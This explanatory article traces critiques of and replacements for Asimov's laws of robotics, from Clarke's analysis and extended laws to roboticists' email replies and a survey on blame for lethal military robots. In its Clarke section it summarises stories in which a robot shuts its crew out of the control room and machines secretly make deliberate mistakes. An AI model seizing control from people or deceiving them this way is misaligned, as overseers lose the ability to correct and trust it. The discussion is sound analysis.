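# Roboticists' replacements for Asimov's laws: from rules for robots to duties for people

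## Rules for robots and rules for the people behind them

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. In the stories, engineers build the laws into each robot's brain, and an ordinary robot cannot knowingly break them. People have quoted the laws for decades as a starting point for governing real machines, but from the 1990s a number of engineers, lawyers and philosophers objected. Some doubted that any machine could follow the laws. Others thought the rules ought to bind the people who design, sell, deploy and use robots, rather than the robots themselves. Several groups then wrote replacements.

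### The Three Laws and what they were for

Asimov first stated all three laws in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. They run as follows, partly in the words that SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* reproduces:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must do what people order it to do, unless obeying them would break the First Law.
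3. A robot "must protect its own existence", provided that this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The laws are numbered by priority, so a robot must disobey any order to hurt someone and must let itself be destroyed if that is necessary to save someone. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the others and forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole.

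Asimov credited the wording of his laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, after a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's earlier stories. Asimov had grown bored with plots in which a robot turns on its creator, and his alternative drew on engineering. *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) quotes a 1980 essay in which he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards like any other machine. His robots would be likeable "because they couldn't help it".

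Still, the laws were there to produce plots. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the Australian consultant Roger Clarke called them a literary device, and he went on to argue that such rules could not reliably constrain real robots. He quotes Asimov's relief that the laws' 61 words were just ambiguous enough to keep supplying new stories. In "Runaround", for example, two men on Mercury send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium. Near the selenium, a toxic gas threatens the robot, so the Third Law makes it retreat. Once it is clear of the gas, the Second Law sends it forward again, and it ends up going round in circles. The men break the loop by putting themselves in danger, which brings the First Law into play.

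Engineers and journalists came to treat this plot device as a design proposal. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his interest in robots to reading Asimov, and Clarke thought the laws influenced working roboticists and software developers "if only subconsciously". In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the site of her research group, CRASAR, the rescue-robot specialist Robin Murphy complained about graduate students who wanted to build robots that followed the Three Laws. She also complained about a researcher who told the press that his group's robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it avoided them only because they were sources of heat.

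People still propose Asimov's laws as real safeguards despite the complaints. According to *Закони робототехніки для ШІ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, the cryptocurrency investor Tyler Winklevoss offered the laws as a protection against dangerous AI in September 2026, and scientists called the idea naive.

One old objection to Asimov's laws has weakened. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who pointed out that the laws are in English and asked how anyone could program that. Engineers can now give a robot rules in English. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system for running a fleet of more than twenty robots, in which a large language model receives a written "Robot Constitution". Its foundational rules adapt Asimov's laws, and further rules cover tasks that are unsafe for the robot and physical limits such as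 how much it can lift. A model may still misapply a rule, so Wilson's objection still has some force, but the case against Asimov's laws now depends more on who should answer for what a robot does.

### Who a rule binds

The addressee of a rule is the party it binds. The aim that delivery robots should not knock people over, for example, can be written as a rule for the robots or as a rule for the people responsible for them.

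- As a command to the robot: "Stop whenever a person is in your path."
- As a duty on the maker: "Do not sell a delivery robot until tests show that, at top speed, it stops before touching a person who steps into its path."

Both sentences serve the same aim, but a robot breaks the command when it hits someone, while a maker breaks the duty when it sells the robot without proper tests, perhaps a year earlier and even if the robot never touches anybody. A maker that ran the tests honestly may have kept its duty even if its robot later hits someone. The command also depends on a robot that can recognize people, whereas the duty needs only a firm that can run tests and someone who can read the results. Murphy's heat-avoiding robot would probably have seemed to obey the command in a demonstration, but a tester working to the maker's duty would have had a reason to try it on somebody in a thick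 coat.

In Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell points out that if a military drone kills someone, the human controller may well be responsible, but no human can break Asimov's laws, because only robots are subject to them. The same problem appears in Asimov's story "Runaround". According to Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), the programmers of the robot Speedy had given the Third Law extra weight because the robot was so expensive. Their decision helped to cause the trouble, but Speedy obeyed its laws throughout, and those laws did not apply to the programmers.

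One way to fix this is to replace Asimov's laws with new ones for people. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) did this in *Principles of robotics*, arguing that the humans who design and use robots must be "the actual subjects of any law". The other way is to keep Asimov's words but apply them to people. The European Parliament did this in a single recital of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation. The Parliament regards the laws as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, since nobody can convert them into machine code.

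If Asimov's laws are addressed to manufacturers instead of robots, the First Law becomes a duty to build safe robots, the Second a duty to give them controls that work, and the Third a duty to make them durable. Asimov later drew much the same comparison with ordinary tools, which should be safe, do their job and stay in one piece. The First Law's inaction clause doesn't fit this comparison, because nobody expects a tool to rescue people. Taken literally, the clause would require manufacturers to build robots that step in whenever a person is about to come to harm. Sorell gives the example of an elderly person with a care robot who decides to take a steep walk and accepts the risk of a fall. If the robot respected that decision, it would violate the First Law. Changing the addressee therefore also changes what the rule demands, and somebody has to decide which parts of it to keep.

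Giving a robot rules can be one way for its maker to carry out the maker's own duty. An owner can train a dog to obey and still have to pay when it bites. Similarly, *AutoRT* gave its robots rules, and nothing in those rules excuses the engineers. The design scholar Richard Coyne (2015), in *the hermeneutical intractability of asimovs three laws of robotics*, comes close to treating rules for robots and rules for people as mutually exclusive. He writes that a move towards Asimov's scenario would require people to stop holding designers, programmers and controllers responsible and to hold the machines responsible instead. That seems too strong, but his worry applies where a robot's rules replace its maker's duty. Murphy and her co-author David Woods called the two outlooks functional morality, which assumes that a robot understands enough to make moral decisions itself, and operational morality,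 which ties what a robot does to the decisions of those who made, deployed and handled it.

### Roles, blame and liability

The people behind a robot have several different roles. The designer decides how it works, including how fast it moves, what it can sense, and what it does when a signal fails. The manufacturer builds it and puts it on the market. The designer and manufacturer are often the same firm, which can then be called "the maker". The owner has bought the robot, the operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work and supervises it, and the user gives it tasks or works alongside it from day to day. One party can hold several of these roles, and several parties can share one. Boden and colleagues give the example of a parent who buys a robot for a child to play with. The parent is the owner and is responsible for supervising the child, who is the user. Bystanders have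 none of these roles but are often the ones who get hurt.

Any of these people might be morally responsible or legally liable for an accident. Moral responsibility means that it is fair to blame someone, which normally requires that they had some control over what happened and some chance of seeing it coming. Legal liability is a duty that a court will enforce, which after an accident is usually a duty to pay. A person or company often has one without the other. An engineer who kept quiet about a known fault may deserve most of the blame while the employer pays all of the compensation, and a company may have to pay even when nobody in it did anything wrong.

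Three kinds of liability come up again and again with robots.

Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and so causing foreseeable harm. The injured person normally has to prove the carelessness.

Product liability is a producer's duty to compensate people harmed by its defective products. Under the European directive of 1985, which the Parliament was discussing in 2017, the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer had been careless.

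Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. The law decides in advance which party must pay, however careful that party was. The 1985 directive imposed one form of it, and many legal systems have others, such as liability for people who keep dangerous animals.

In its resolution, the European Parliament accepted that the existing rules apply to damage that robots cause, that no robot could itself be liable, and that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable. But it also claimed that the traditional rules will not suffice once a robot can make autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who should pay. This claim is most convincing for negligence, where the injured person must find a human who could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did. It is less convincing for strict liability, which needs only a party that the law has named beforehand.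 Product liability falls in between, because the injured person need not prove carelessness but must still show a defect, which may be hard if the robot has changed its behaviour by learning since it left the factory.

### Four questions for any set of rules

Rule sets for robotics differ a good deal in tone and length. Four questions are more useful for comparing them than how wise they sound.

1. Whom does the rule bind? It might be a robot, a company, a particular employee or "humans" in general. The vaguer the addressee, the easier it is for each party to point at another.
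2. Does it apply before use, during use or after harm? A testing requirement applies before use, a speed limit during use, and a duty to compensate after harm.
3. What counts as a breach? An inspector can check whether a robot stopped within half a metre. Whether it "allowed harm" is something people can argue about for years.
4. Who finds out, and who pays? Somebody has to notice the breach, get hold of the evidence and have the money to put things right.

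Asimov's laws work poorly as real rules, though this is no criticism of them as fiction. They bind the robot, and they apply at the moment it acts. The idea of breaking them is strange, because the robot's circuitry is supposed to make that physically impossible, and the stories depend on disputes about what "harm" and "human" mean. The laws also provide no remedy when someone is harmed, and a robot couldn't compensate anyone because it owns nothing.

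The maker's duty from the delivery-robot example is better, though not in every respect. It binds the manufacturer and applies before use, and a manufacturer breaches it by a definite act, selling a robot that has not passed the test. But someone still has to ask for the test results, and the duty does not settle who compensates a person knocked down by a properly tested robot.

### An invented case: the hospital delivery robot

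In a hypothetical hospital, one remote supervisor watches twelve delivery robots over a wireless link. The robots move through the corridors at 1.2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. When the link to one robot drops for 3 seconds, the robot keeps moving, covers 3.6 metres unsupervised, and knocks down a patient.

The maker blames the hospital for putting one person in charge of twelve robots, the hospital blames the supervisor, whose job was to watch the robots, and the supervisor blames the maker because its robot kept operating without a communication link.

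Each of these complaints has some basis. A supervisor who divides attention evenly among twelve robots watches each one for 5 seconds per minute, so a 3-second gap can easily pass while the supervisor is looking at another screen. If the stop command travels over the same link, even a supervisor watching the right screen could not have sent it. Here the hospital, which chose the staffing, and the supervisor, who did the watching, share the operator's role, and the patient is a bystander.

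The facts do not show whether the maker had told the hospital how many robots one person could safely watch, whether the hospital knew that its wireless coverage was patchy in that corridor, or whether the robot carried a sensor that should have detected the patient even without a wireless link.

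## 1993–1994: Roger Clarke's case that rules cannot reliably constrain robots

Roger Clarke made his case against the Three Laws in two linked articles in the professional magazine *IEEE Computer*, published in December 1993 and January 1994. He treated Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about the consequences of designing robots to follow the laws. In each story, Asimov puts such robots in a new situation and works out how they would behave, and Clarke asked whether an engineer who built them should expect the same problems. He ignored the stories' publication order and literary merits, and sorted them by what goes wrong.

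Clarke thought this was worth doing partly because the laws had some influence on working roboticists. The science-fiction novelist Robert J. Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, had flatly denied that the laws guided research on artificial intelligence. Both could be right, since a rule can shape what an engineer hopes for without being written into the engineer's code. In any case, Clarke's exercise is worth doing as long as somebody is tempted by the laws, even if they aren't popular in laboratories.

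### What goes wrong in the stories

The first problem is that words are ambiguous. In "Risk", a man orders a robot to pull a control bar "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than he is, bends the bar and ruins an experiment. "Harm" is harder to define than "firmly". The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. "Human" may be the hardest word to define, because whoever writes the definition decides whom the First Law protects. Clarke pointed out that a designer could define humans by skin colour or accent without changing the law's wording. A current language model would probably interpret "firmly" correctly, but better language skills would not stop a designer from choosing a bad definition on purpose.

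Even if the laws were clearly worded, a robot would have to use judgment to apply them. In "Robbie", Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie, moving at full speed, snatches a girl named Gloria out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. The First Law forbids him to hurt Gloria or to let the tractor hit her, so he has to weigh a small harm against a large one, and the law includes no method for doing so. Some of Asimov's later robots compare the number of people who would be harmed, because judging each person's worth would take so long that the robot would freeze. Counting people does not help a robot choose between probably bruising one person and possibly killing another. It also does not help a robot work out which of two people fighting is the attacker, so the robot may restrain the victim.

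Asimov's later novels dealt with this by making the laws a matter of degree. On some planets in *The Robots of Dawn*, the Third Law is stronger than usual compared with the Second, so a robot would question an order to destroy itself. Harm through action generally counts for more than harm through inaction, and robots choose how fast and how forcefully to respond. Predicting such a robot would take education, concentration and a taste for rigorous reasoning. Clarke suspected that many people would find it easier to let the robot decide.

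Clarke's main example of deadlock is Speedy, the robot in "Runaround" that circles the selenium because its order is weak and its instinct for self-protection is strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the order pulls the robot toward the selenium with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100 divided by its distance in metres. At 100 metres the push is 1, so the robot advances. At 25 metres the push is 4, so it retreats. At 50 metres the push equals the pull, so the robot stays at that distance. An urgent order with a pull of 20 would bring it to within 5 metres.

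A single law can also cause deadlock, when two people are in equal danger or give contradictory orders. Asimov's novels call this "roblock". A robot can escape it by picking one option at random and sticking to it, as Asimov's more advanced robots do, but then nobody can predict its choice. Clarke also noticed that Asimov seems not to have addressed whether the laws still operate while a robot is under orders to do nothing until it hears its name. If they don't, an attacker could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

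"Little Lost Robot" raises the problem of audit, or how to check that a robot carries the laws it should. The people in the story work for short spells in gamma radiation, which does them little harm, but their robots keep dragging them out of it. Officials therefore obtain robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause, so they may not injure anyone but need not rescue anyone. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Clarke concluded that an incomplete law can be dangerous and that people need a way to detect robots altered by mistake or sabotage. He doubted that anyone could devise effective tests for complex systems that also have to face an enemy.

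In another story, "The Machine That Won the War", the people are unreliable. The computer receives poor data, and each manager responsible for it secretly adjusts the data or the settings by intuition.

Two further difficulties concern people's control over working robots. In "Reason", a robot decides it can hold an energy beam steadier than the crew can, and shuts them out of the control room. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that run the world's economy make deliberate mistakes so that people will still feel needed. The machines in both stories can claim to be protecting people, as the First Law requires.

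The other difficulty is adapting robots to change. Asimov's manufacturer leases its robots and withdraws them within 25 years, but a robot sold to a customer may stay in service with old faults and values. Clarke thought that changing existing software was at least ten times harder than writing a replacement. He expected a robot's values to be scattered through its programs, so a later society with, say, more concern for animals could not simply replace them. He also wrote that robots would resist destruction under the Third Law. This looks like a slip, because he had already observed that an order to submit to dismantling falls under the Second Law, which outranks the Third.

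### The extended laws

In the second article, Clarke argued that the Three Laws do not explain even how the robots in the stories behave, because the robots seem to follow further rules that Asimov never listed. Clarke wrote these rules down and added them to Asimov's four laws (the original three and the Zeroth Law of 1985) to get the set below. Laws One to Four each give way to any law above them, and within Laws Two and Three, clause (a) takes priority over clause (b).

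| Law | What a robot must do | The gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | Act only if its actions are subject to the laws | "Robbie" assumes that a robot would break down before it could violate the First Law, but no law makes it stop |
| Law Zero | Not harm humanity, or let it come to harm | Asimov's addition: the First Law alone would have a robot save one person at everyone else's expense |
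| Law One | Not injure a person, or let one come to harm | Asimov's First Law, now below Law Zero |
| Law Two (a) | Obey people | Asimov's Second Law |
| Law Two (b) | Obey superordinate robots, meaning robots in charge of it | Some stories have robot overseers, but the Second Law covers only human orders |
| Law Three (a) | Protect its superordinate robot | A robot depends on its overseer and may have to sacrifice itself for it |
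| Law Three (b) | Protect itself | Asimov's Third Law |
| Law Four | Do the job it has been programmed for | Without this, someone would have to keep giving it orders |
| Procreation Law | Help to make only robots that are subject to the laws | Otherwise a robot could build a lawless one |

Each addition creates its own problem. Under the Meta-Law, a robot must monitor its own compliance and report or shut down if something is wrong. But the monitor can be faulty too, and so can any second monitor added to watch it. Clarke thought the Meta-Law might strain the technology and perhaps logic itself. He concluded that "robotic behavior cannot be entirely automated", since someone outside the robot has to design and maintain it.

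The clauses on superordinate robots create a chain of command, where an overseer may answer to a higher overseer. Clarke objected that lasting human institutions, such as democracies, avoid giving anyone the final word and let different bodies check one another. His extended laws include no such checks, and he said robots would need more laws to govern their relations with each other.

Clarke took the growing list as a warning. Asimov's laws had appealed to people because they were short, but Clarke had turned them into nine rules just by writing down what the stories already assumed. More rules also create more possible conflicts, since three rules can clash in 3 different pairs and nine rules in 36. He admitted that even the extended set would not always produce the right behaviour. An engineer would need something much more formal, but its content would have to come from ethics, and so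 from some kind of political process. He expected that process to produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

Clarke's extended set of laws still binds only robots. The Procreation Law shows this best. When Clarke introduced it, he remarked that it would have to be illegal for human manufacturers to make a robot outside the laws. But the rule he then drafted applies only to robots that build robots, and the list contains no ban on human manufacturers.

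### What Clarke asked of people

After drawing up the extended laws, Clarke suggested two ways of using rules like Asimov's. Engineers could try to build them into robots, or they could use them as guidelines for their own work, from the first idea for a system through design, testing, use and maintenance. He spent the rest of the article on the guidelines.

Clarke first considered whose interests count. Asimov's laws protect everyone equally and give a robot's owner no special treatment, but real information systems serve whoever pays for them. Clarke thought organisations had started to consult users mainly because it brought better returns, and that other people affected by a system got even less attention. He wanted professional bodies to take up the interests of all these groups, and cited precedents: consumer representatives who helped set requirements for electronic payment systems,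 unions that negotiated over new technology, and public impact statements for large projects. In the hospital example, patients would have had a say before the delivery robots arrived.

He also wanted designers to count human activity, such as reading dials or acting on what a computer displays, as part of the system. Designers should not word a machine's output so that it sounds more authoritative than it is, and users should have to keep using their own expertise.

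Clarke's advice on which decisions to automate has aged less well. He warned against giving machines any decision that a known procedure could not settle from well-defined data. But in AutoRT, a language model has to apply general safety rules to a fleet of robots. Clarke did call the dividing line provisional and expected it to move.

Clarke recommended two layers of control to manage risk. A first-order control acts on the robot or on the people who build and run it, and a second-order control checks that the first-order control works. If a delivery robot is supposed to stop when it loses its wireless link, the stopping function is the first-order control. The second-order control might be a monthly test in which a technician cuts the link and records how far the robot travels, with a manager checking that the tests take place. If the hospital in the earlier example had done this, it could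 have discovered the 3.6 metres of unsupervised movement before a patient encountered it.

Clarke also wanted the law to establish in advance who would be responsible for any harm. This is easy in most of Asimov's stories, where the manufacturer still owns the robots its customers use. In most real jurisdictions, Clarke saw uncertainty, gaps in protection, high costs and long delays. Courts could decide the size of a payment later, but naming the responsible party beforehand would give that party a reason to take care. He left the choice of party to each jurisdiction and asked professionals to press legislators to make that choice.

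Finally, Clarke asked professional associations to revise their codes of ethics. He said such codes mostly record standards that members already share, so they offered little guidance on the risks of new machines.

These recommendations are very different from Asimov's laws, but they are not yet a set of rules. Clarke told professionals, legislators and associations what subjects their duties should cover, but mostly left the wording to them. An inspector could not use his article to decide whether a particular firm had done wrong. In 2011 the article reappeared as a chapter of the book *Machine Ethics*, alongside chapters such as "Towards the Ethical Robot", an odd placement for work that ends with advice to people.

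### How far the stories support his conclusion

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov started with, and that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" by drawing up and applying a set of rules. Elsewhere he made more cautious claims that are easier to defend. He wrote that some of the laws' weaknesses were "probably inherent in any set of laws", and that many were likely to turn up in any code of conduct for robots.

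Fiction can supply a counterexample to the claim that robots which follow the Three Laws will always keep people safe. One coherent case in which they don't is enough to refute the claim, even if the case is invented. But a story cannot show how often such cases would arise. And because the author also controls how the machinery works, a failure may come from the machinery rather than from the laws.

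Speedy, for example, should never circle on a strict reading of the laws, because obedience outranks self-protection and he ought to walk into the danger and fetch the selenium. He circles because the robot brains in Asimov's fiction treat the ranking as a contest of strengths. Enforcing a strict ranking would stop the circling but make Robbie's rescue of Gloria impossible, since both hitting her and leaving her break the First Law. Worse, almost anything a robot does carries some tiny risk to somebody, and under a strict ranking that risk would override every order. Engineers must therefore choose between robots that can hardly move and robots whose conduct depends on how the laws are weighted. This is a better argument than any one of the stories, and it does not depend on Asimov's imaginary physics.

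Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, also read Asimov's stories as tests, in their case of how badly people and robots cope together with the unexpected. They complained that the functional morality assumed in the stories is entertaining but leaves out operational morality. The stories are therefore much better at revealing flaws in a robot's rules than flaws in a company's testing.

The failure of Asimov's laws doesn't show that every set of rules would fail. Some of the difficulties Clarke raises do look general, since any broad rule needs interpretation, any rule needs someone to check it, and most rules eventually need revision. Others are specific to Asimov's laws, such as the duty to obey anyone. Narrow rules avoid many of these problems. A mechanical governor can limit a delivery robot to walking pace without the robot knowing what a human is. The robot could still behave badly,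 for example by blocking a fire exit, but the governor would limit its speed. Clarke's argument is strong against broad rules like "do no harm" but weak against narrow ones like a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second.

Clarke's conclusion also depends on what "reliably" means. He is right if it means "without ever failing", but brakes and lifts sometimes fail too, and people still use them. If it means "rarely enough for the job", the answer depends on failure rates, which no story contains. Suppose the hospital's twelve robots each meet 200 people a day, or 2,400 in all. If their safety rules fail once in 10,000 meetings, the hospital will have a failure about every four days. At one failure in 10 million meetings, the average wait is more than eleven years. The hospital can only find out its robots' failure rate through testing.

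Clarke did not address the objection that rules for people are also ambiguous, call for judgment, conflict with each other and are hard to audit. If those faults are fatal for robot laws, they should arguably be fatal for professional guidelines too. Probably the best answer is that a court can interpret a vague duty after the event, question the engineer who misread it and make the employer pay. When a robot misapplies its First Law, nobody is there to correct it at the time, and it has no money to pay damages afterwards. Addressing rules to people doesn't make them clearer, but institutions already exist to handle unclear rules for people.

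### The fifty principles of 2019

Twenty-five years later, Clarke (2019) wrote instructions for organisations in *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI*. The article, the second of three on responsible AI, repeats several of his old recommendations but does not cite his analysis of Asimov. He collected 30 sets of principles, 22 of them specifically about AI, from governments, companies, campaign groups, academics and professional bodies. He sorted their contents into 10 themes and 50 principles, which he meant to cover robots, including self-driving vehicles, as well as other kinds of AI.

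Clarke's later principles are all instructions to "each entity responsible" for AI in any of five phases: research, invention, innovation, dissemination and application. They include his two layers of control from 1994, requiring these entities to make sure that safeguards are in place and effective, and to audit both the safeguards and the controls on them. Clarke had once asked for legal responsibility to be clear in advance. He now told organisations to make sure that anyone can find out who is responsible, which is close to the aim of the robot register that the British drafters suggested in 2010. Organisations must also provide complaints procedures, appeals and redress.

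Companies already assess risks to themselves. To protect people other than the owner, Clarke wanted companies to repeat the assessment from the standpoint of each group that a system affects. These groups include "usees", his word for people who never use a system but are affected by it, such as a patient in a corridor full of delivery robots.

In 1994 Clarke had hoped for better professional codes. By 2019 he thought that ethical discussion rarely changed what organisations did, and that company directors' legal duty to put the company first left them little room to consider anyone else's interests. He therefore attached his principles to risk assessment, which firms do anyway. He also complained that a 2017 document from the engineers' association IEEE put so many of its suggestions in the passive voice that few obligations clearly fell on engineers or their employers.

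Clarke then scored the 30 source documents against his list. On average they covered only 10 of the 50 principles, even though he gave credit for any trace of a principle. Documents from companies, industry groups and professional associations averaged 13%, while those from academics, campaign groups and governments averaged between 23% and 25%. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines scored highest, at 74%. The scores are some evidence of how narrow the industry documents were, but Clarke had built the list by pooling these same documents, so a short one was bound to score badly. He later used the list to score the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in May 2019, which got 40%. That November he scored his own government's principles in the same way in *The Australian Department of Industry's 'AI Ethics Principles' of September / November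 2019* (Clarke, 2019). He published a short version of the list for professionals, *Principles for Responsible AI* (Clarke, 2020), the following January.

Clarke eventually wrote a broad set of duties for organisations, which he called moral obligations that no authority could impose, although some were already law in some places. Unlike Asimov's laws, these principles are not ranked, and Clarke expected organisations to make trade-offs when two of them conflict. Some need a good deal of interpretation before anyone could apply them to a robot. One principle is that organisations should have people review decisions before a system acts on them. A delivery robot decides where to steer many times a minute, and no supervisor could approve each turn, so someone has to settle which decisions the principle covers.

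The principles also do little to divide responsibilities. Clarke had noticed that his sources hardly ever distinguished between, for example, manufacturers and operators, but his own fifty instructions are the same for everybody, and he left versions for particular roles to later work. In the hospital example, the maker and the hospital would both have to ensure human control over the robots, and the principles do not specify which of them should have made sure that a robot stops when its link drops.

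## 2006–2008: What roboticists said about the laws and about blame

Clarke had looked for the weaknesses of Asimov's laws in Asimov's stories. Twelve years later, Lee McCauley, who worked on robotics at the University of Memphis, asked some of the people who build robots. He had learned from Asimov's essays that Asimov fully expected engineers to build the laws into real robots, and he wondered whether researchers had ever seriously considered doing so. He emailed a handful of people he had met or whose papers he knew. He explained that Asimov meant the laws to be embedded so deeply in a robot's brain that the robot could not break them, and asked how feasible it might be to implement them in future intelligent robots.

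Almost everyone answered, and McCauley published five replies, with permission, on the University of Memphis page *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. The page is undated, but the emails probably date from the first half of 2006, because Aaron Sloman, who wrote one of the replies, put up his own web page about the laws soon after the exchange, and McCauley had read it by 9 June 2006.

### Five replies

James Kuffner, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, wrote that computers deal only with logical or numerical problems, so somebody would first have to turn an ambiguous phrase like "come to harm" into such a problem.

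Doug Blank, who taught computer science at Bryn Mawr College, said that most robots could not recognize a person, and that "human" was the easiest concept in the laws. A robot would also need to recognize harm, intentions and itself, and to predict the results of different actions. He said a robot able to do all this would probably not run on a list of readable rules. Its behaviour would come from many lower-level systems, so it would follow spoken rules about as well as people do. Engineers couldn't wire the rules into the hardware either, because they wouldn't know the robot's internal language. Blank compared wiring them in to using brain surgery to stop people from breaking the law.

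Robots have since become much better at spotting people, which removes the easiest part of Blank's objection. The rest of it fits a system like AutoRT fairly well. Its engineers can give the language model written rules, but they cannot make those rules impossible for the model to break, which is what McCauley had asked about.

David Bourne, a principal scientist in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, thought nobody could know for certain whether a given instruction would drive a robot through a human being. He still thought a robot arm should check whether someone is in the way before it makes a fast move, although the check may miss someone. The check is also an action that could have consequences, so a robot programmed to be certain would never finish checking.

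Bourne particularly disliked the Third Law, which ranks a robot's self-protection below obeying orders. Bourne argued that people make so many programming mistakes that a robot should question a command that would damage it, and that most robots already refuse to move faster or push harder than their design allows. Bourne compared Asimov's ranking to a military chain of command, where a private may have to die because the officer is supposed to know better. But armies make exceptions for commanders on the spot who know more, and a tribunal, which Asimov's laws lack, decides afterwards who was right.

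Maja Mataric, a professor at the University of Southern California, wrote that every roboticist knows the laws but nobody takes them seriously enough to put them in a robotics textbook. This fits Sawyer's claim that the laws did not guide research. Mataric said this was because safety software is complex and spread through a robot's control system, so engineers can't easily break it down into a hierarchy of short rules. Clarke had expected much the same of a robot's values. Mataric still considered the laws' general aims a priority for any robot that deals with people.

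Sloman, a professor of artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the University of Birmingham, objected to the laws on moral and practical grounds. He called them "pretty silly" and a form of racialism or speciesism. He saw no reason to subject a robot to different ethical laws if it were as intelligent as a person, had been around as long and had as many friends and dependents, and he thought that building Asimov's laws into such a robot would sometimes be unethical. As a practical objection, he pointed out that a parent may forcibly restrain a child who is about to do something dangerous, while the same act by a stranger might count as harm. Like Clarke, he noticed that the laws include no method for weighing one harm against another.

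Sloman wrote that the designers of robots that are not humanlike have the same responsibilities as the designers of other complex systems that can cause harm, such as nuclear power plants, chemical plants, giant dams and weapons. This is the only passage in the five emails that deals with the duties of the people who make robots, and McCauley had not asked about those duties.

Sloman's standard for "humanlike" is so demanding that it leaves designers responsible for any robot on sale today, even one that talks fluently. In practice, his position was that robots need no special laws because their designers already have duties. This is attractive because nobody has to define "harm" for a machine. Sloman mentioned only designers, but his comparison with chemical plants also supports duties for operators, since a company can run a well-designed plant badly. He also expected most threats from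 robots to be tiny by comparison for the foreseeable future, partly because AI progress was so hard. That prediction has dated more than the rest of his argument.

### McCauley's oath

McCauley wrote up the exchange in a 2007 paper. He admitted the replies were unscientific, but thought they made clear why the laws were impractical. He also thought they put ethical issues at the forefront of researchers' minds. That is a generous reading of the published emails. Sloman wrote about ethics at length and Mataric called safety a priority, but Kuffner and Blank wrote only about why the laws are hard to program. All five worked at universities or colleges, so the replies are weak evidence about engineers at firms that sell robots.

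McCauley concluded that the burden falls on roboticists, who should hold themselves to a standard that resembles the Hippocratic Oath and preserves the spirit of Asimov's laws. He also suggested safety constraints that engineers could build into intelligent robots.

An oath binds the engineer rather than the robot, but a promise to do no harm is no more precise when a person makes it, and the engineer who makes it may not be the one who decides when the robot goes on sale. Licensing bodies and courts, much more than the oath, deal with doctors' misconduct and with compensation. A roboticist who later made a similar proposal, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Heart and the Chip*, pointed out that doctors do not universally need to take the oath to be certified. The roboticist did not want to make it a condition for roboticists either, but did want the profession to consider making an oath "standard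 practice", partly for the bond it creates between teachers and pupils.

### A survey on lethal robots

In 2007 Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology asked a question that McCauley had left out, and put it to a much larger group: who is responsible when a robot kills someone by mistake? They asked only about military robots, and the US Army Research Office paid for the work. In the same project they were designing an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. Their 2007 technical report, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, covered everyone who answered. Their shorter 2008 paper of the same title covered only the roboticists.

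The survey ran online until 27 October 2007. To reach roboticists, Moshkina and Arkin advertised in the newsletter and magazine of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, handed out leaflets at three robotics events, and posted to robotics newsgroups. They looked for other participants through online discussion groups, talks, a military training programme at their university, and press coverage in outlets such as *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied.

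Everyone except the legislators had to request a personal link, which kept them from answering twice. The survey drew 517 responses, of which 430 were complete enough to use. Of these 430 people, 234 had robotics research experience, 127 had military experience and 69 had made policy. Moshkina and Arkin counted the remaining 116, who had none of this experience, as the general public.

The respondents were self-selected, and did not represent the wider population, as Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged. Moshkina and Arkin trusted the roboticists' answers more, and ran statistical tests only on those, because roboticists all had internet access and the advertisements had reached a large part of the profession. This suggests that most roboticists could have taken part, but not that those who did were typical, since people who volunteer for a survey on killer robots may well have unusually strong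 views about them. Some people probably also dropped out because the subject made them uncomfortable. Moshkina and Arkin gave that explanation for the 43% of the 87 unusable responses that broke off at the questions about where it would be acceptable to use soldiers and robots.

"Roboticist" here means anyone who reported research experience in robotics, and a quarter of the group did not claim significant experience with robots. Nearly half were in their twenties, so many were probably students. About nine in ten were men, and 52% had grown up in the United States.

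### Who is responsible for a lethal error

Moshkina and Arkin asked about two kinds of military robot. A soldier controls one kind, which they called a robot "as an extension" of the soldier. The other kind is autonomous and makes its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. For each kind, they asked respondents to suppose that the robot had taken a human life in error, and "to what extent could EACH of the following parties be responsible?" Respondents could rate each party on a five-point scale ("very significantly", "significantly", "somewhat", "a little" or "not at all") or answer that they had no opinion. The table gives the share of roboticists who chose one of the top two ratings.

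| Party | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier in control | 90% | not offered |
| Higher-level military authorities | 69% | 79% |
| Robot designer | 42% | 71% |
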